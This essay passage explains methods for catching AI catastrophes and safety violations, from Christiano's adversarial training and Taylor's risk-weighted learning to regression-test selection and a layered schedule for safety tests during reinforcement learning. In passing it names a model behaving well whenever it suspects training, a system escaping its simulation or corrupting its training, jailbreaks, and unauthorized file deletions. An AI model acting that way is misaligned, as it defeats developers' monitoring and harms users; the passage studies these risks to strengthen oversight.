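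The argument needs a good measure of each decision's value, and it assumes that the system can't quickly corrupt its own training or take resources from people. The mathematical guarantee covers only convex problems, so for neural networks Christiano relies on an informal argument that training finds good behaviour about as easily as bad. He points out that many small decisions can add up to a disaster if people don't understand their combined effect. One reader objected that the low-stakes case leaves out the problem of making a model pursue its objective reliably in new situations.

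His earlier post *Learning with catastrophes* (2016) covers events that must not happen even once. During training, a judge can examine any record of observations and actions, including invented ones, and decide whether it shows a catastrophe, but in real use there is no time to ask the judge. A learner is measured by its chance of ever causing a catastrophe and by how well it does otherwise.

With unlimited computing, a developer could search every possible situation before each real task for one in which the model causes a catastrophe, train the model against it, and repeat until the search finds none. There are far too many situations to do this, so Christiano suggests training a second model to find the catastrophic ones. The second model tries N times, and the developer moves on to the real task only if every attempt fails. By the rule of three, 3,000 failed attempts show with 95% confidence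 that the second model succeeds less than 0.1% of the time, but they don't show that other situations are safe.

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* notes that users may search harder for such situations than the developer did, and that a model may behave well whenever it suspects it is in training.

Christiano also assumes that some way of acting is never catastrophic, whatever happens. A reader called this a strong assumption. If the judge looks only at outcomes and anything can happen in the agent's environment, a disaster can follow however the agent acts. The judge must therefore ask whether the agent made a terrible decision, and a powerful system may make ones that look harmless to a human. Christiano proposes using a team of people and AI systems that is more capable than the model in training as the judge.

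### How a good guess about danger saves trials

*Online Learning 2* describes researcher Jessica Taylor's proposal for finding catastrophes with fewer trials. A learner tries K options in a training phase where catastrophes do no real harm, then chooses one to use. Each option's score is its reward minus (its risk divided by τ), where τ is a very small tolerance for risk. If τ is one in a million, an option's certainty of causing a catastrophe lowers its score by a million points.

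If the learner tests the options only on ordinary inputs, the number of trials it needs grows in proportion to

K(b + 1/τ)² ln(1/δ) / g²,

where b is the highest possible reward, g is how far below the best option the chosen one may fall, and δ is the permitted chance of failure. With b = 1, the squared term is about a trillion.

Suppose the developer has a rough idea of which inputs are dangerous, and tests the options on those as well. The guess can be inaccurate, as long as it gives every dangerous input at least 1/a of its true share of the danger. The term (b + 1/τ)² then becomes (b + a(g + b))². With a = 100 and g = 0.1, this is about 12,000, roughly 80 million times smaller than before.

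A reader of *Online Learning 2* suggested in a comment that simply trying an option repeatedly would lead to a similar conclusion. The reply was that, with ordinary inputs, the number of trials would still depend on 1/τ, while the new method replaces 1/τ with a. The reply included a concession that the dependence on the square of a was almost certainly unnecessary.

The hard part is making a guess that includes every dangerous input for every option. If the developer thinks of the delete command but not the clean-up script, *a* becomes infinite and the guarantee no longer holds. The method also requires knowing how often each input occurs in real use, and at least one option must carry no risk. Catastrophes in the training phase must also be harmless, which would no longer be true if the system escaped its simulation.

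### How software companies choose tests

Programmers face a milder version of the same choice in regression testing, where they rerun old tests after changing a program to check that nothing has broken. Large companies have too many tests to run them all after every change.

By 2018, Facebook was using a system that learned from past results which tests a code change was likely to break. Facebook's *Predictive test selection* reports that the system caught more than 99.9% of faulty changes while running a third of the tests that depended on the changed code. This halved the cost of testing.

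The system caught a smaller share of individual test failures, a little over 95%. A faulty change often breaks several tests, and one failure is enough to reveal it. If each failing test has an independent 95% chance of running, a change that breaks three tests has a 99.99% chance of being caught. A violation of a safety rule that only one test covers would have only a 95% chance.

*Targeted Test Selection Approach in Continuous Integration* (Plyusnin, Antonov and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer system at T-Technologies. On live data, it ran 15% of the tests, cut the time spent running tests by a factor of 5.9 and detected over 95% of failures. On past data from a mobile app with 6,580 tests, its top-ranked 0.8% of tests included 60% of the failures, while a random sample of the same size would include about 0.8% of them. The company also runs tests on each day's combined changes overnight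 and uses the data to train the system.

These systems depend on past failures, which are a poor guide to new ones. *Predictive Test Optimization Without Historical Failure Data* (Jungwirth, Nömmer and colleagues, 2026) covers self-driving software at BMW, the code-checking program Teamscale and the development platform GitLab. In these projects, 39% of failing tests had no recorded earlier failure. A developer who sampled only tests with past failures would miss all of these, which is a strong reason to give every test a minimum sampling rate.

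Jungwirth and colleagues trained a selector on which tests programmers had edited together with which code. They scored each method by how early it ran the failing tests, where 1 is close to perfect and 0.5 is equal to random order. Their selector scored 0.91, 0.88 and 0.86 on the three projects, compared with 0.96, 0.93 and 0.98 for one trained on past failures. It did relatively well when the failing tests had little history. It did worst at BMW, on a failing test that covered a large part of the code and had not changed during the study.

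### Why safety tests are different

A software change comes with a list of edited files, which helps to show which tests matter. A training step can change every weight in a model, so a developer choosing safety tests has no such list. The developer can still look at the kind of task in the latest training data, but this is a much weaker clue.

Random outcomes cause a bigger problem. An ordinary regression test should give the same result each time it runs on the same code. Programmers call a test "flaky" if it doesn't, and try to remove its results. Jungwirth and colleagues found that over 90% of 1,065 test failures in one open-source program were flaky. Plyusnin and colleagues rerun failing tests several times to confirm the result, and filter out unstable tests.

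Rerunning failed safety tests in the same way would hide rare violations. If a model deletes files without permission in one output in 1,000, a deletion test with 20 outputs fails about 2% of the time. When it does fail, a rerun passes about 98% of the time, and a developer who trusted the rerun would dismiss a real violation. The right way to confirm the failure is to examine the output that caused it, for example by asking a second judge, because an unauthorized deletion is a violation even if the model behaves well on the next attempt.

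Random outcomes also make it harder to train a selector. In the deletion example, 98% of the test results from a faulty model would be recorded as passes. When Jungwirth and colleagues deliberately reversed 10% of the training labels, the selector that learned from past failures became significantly worse on all three projects. At low violation rates, far more of the safety-test labels would be misleading.

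### A schedule with several layers

A developer can combine these ideas by running different checks at different times. Tests that need almost no compute, such as comparing two lists of files, can run on every training rollout. As the compute a test needs approaches zero, the allocation formula sets its share to 1. If the training tasks include file management and the model deletes files in one rollout in 1,000, checking all 512 rollouts in each step finds a deletion after about 2.5 steps on average. The deletion test still needs its own prompts, in case training moves to tasks where deletions don't occur.

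In October 2026, OpenAI reported in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* that it monitors every reinforcement learning run of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. A monitor can cover every run without applying every test to every output. Applying 1,000 tests to each of the 5.1 million rollouts in the earlier example would take 5.1 billion verdicts. Instead, the monitor can check some rollouts from each run, or check all rollouts for a few serious kinds of misbehaviour.

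For the tests that need new outputs, the developer might divide the original budget of 10 million as follows:

| When | What runs | Outputs to judge over the whole run |
|---|---|---|
| Every step | The 10 serious tests, 20 outputs each | 2 million |
| Every step | 30 of the other 990 tests at random, 20 outputs each | 6 million |
| Every 1,000 steps | All 1,000 tests, 100 outputs each | 1 million |
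| Before release | All 1,000 tests, 1,000 outputs each | 1 million |

The schedule runs the serious tests at every step, more often than the formula's rate of 46%. This adds little to the expected harm, as the earlier table shows, and gives a better chance of catching brief violations. If the developer adapts the 30 random draws to recent violations, about ten should still be spread evenly over the whole group, so every test keeps a minimum rate of 1%.

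The next table compares this schedule with running 50 random tests at every step. It assumes that all the random draws are uniform.

| | 50 random tests per step | Layered: serious tests | Layered: other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean delay if every output is a violation | 20 steps | 1 step | 32 steps |
| Mean delay at 1 violation in 1,000 outputs | 1,010 steps | 50 steps | 1,430 steps |
| Chance of catching a 100-step violation at that rate | 9% | 87% | 7% |
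| Upper limit on the released model's violation rate after a clean record | 13.9% for 50 tests, none for 950 | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Ordinary violations take longer to find because the layered schedule checks about 0.7 outputs per step on each ordinary test instead of one. If serious violations do 100 times as much harm as ordinary ones, total expected harm during training is still about 27% lower. This reduction is smaller than the formula's 40% because a fifth of the budget now goes to full sweeps.

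Each of the sweeps run every 1,000 steps has less than a 10% chance of finding a violation that happens once in 1,000 outputs. The sweeps are more useful for finding common violations that the random draws missed. If a violation occurs in 3% of outputs, the next sweep has a 95% chance of finding it.

The sweep before release should use new prompts, check for known faults, and include realistic work. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes retesting the model against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) from earlier testing, running new automated attacks, and simulating more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. In the simulation, the model received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol did.

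If the final sweep finds a violation, the developer will need another sweep after retraining, so it is wise to budget for at least two. In this example, a second sweep means another million outputs.
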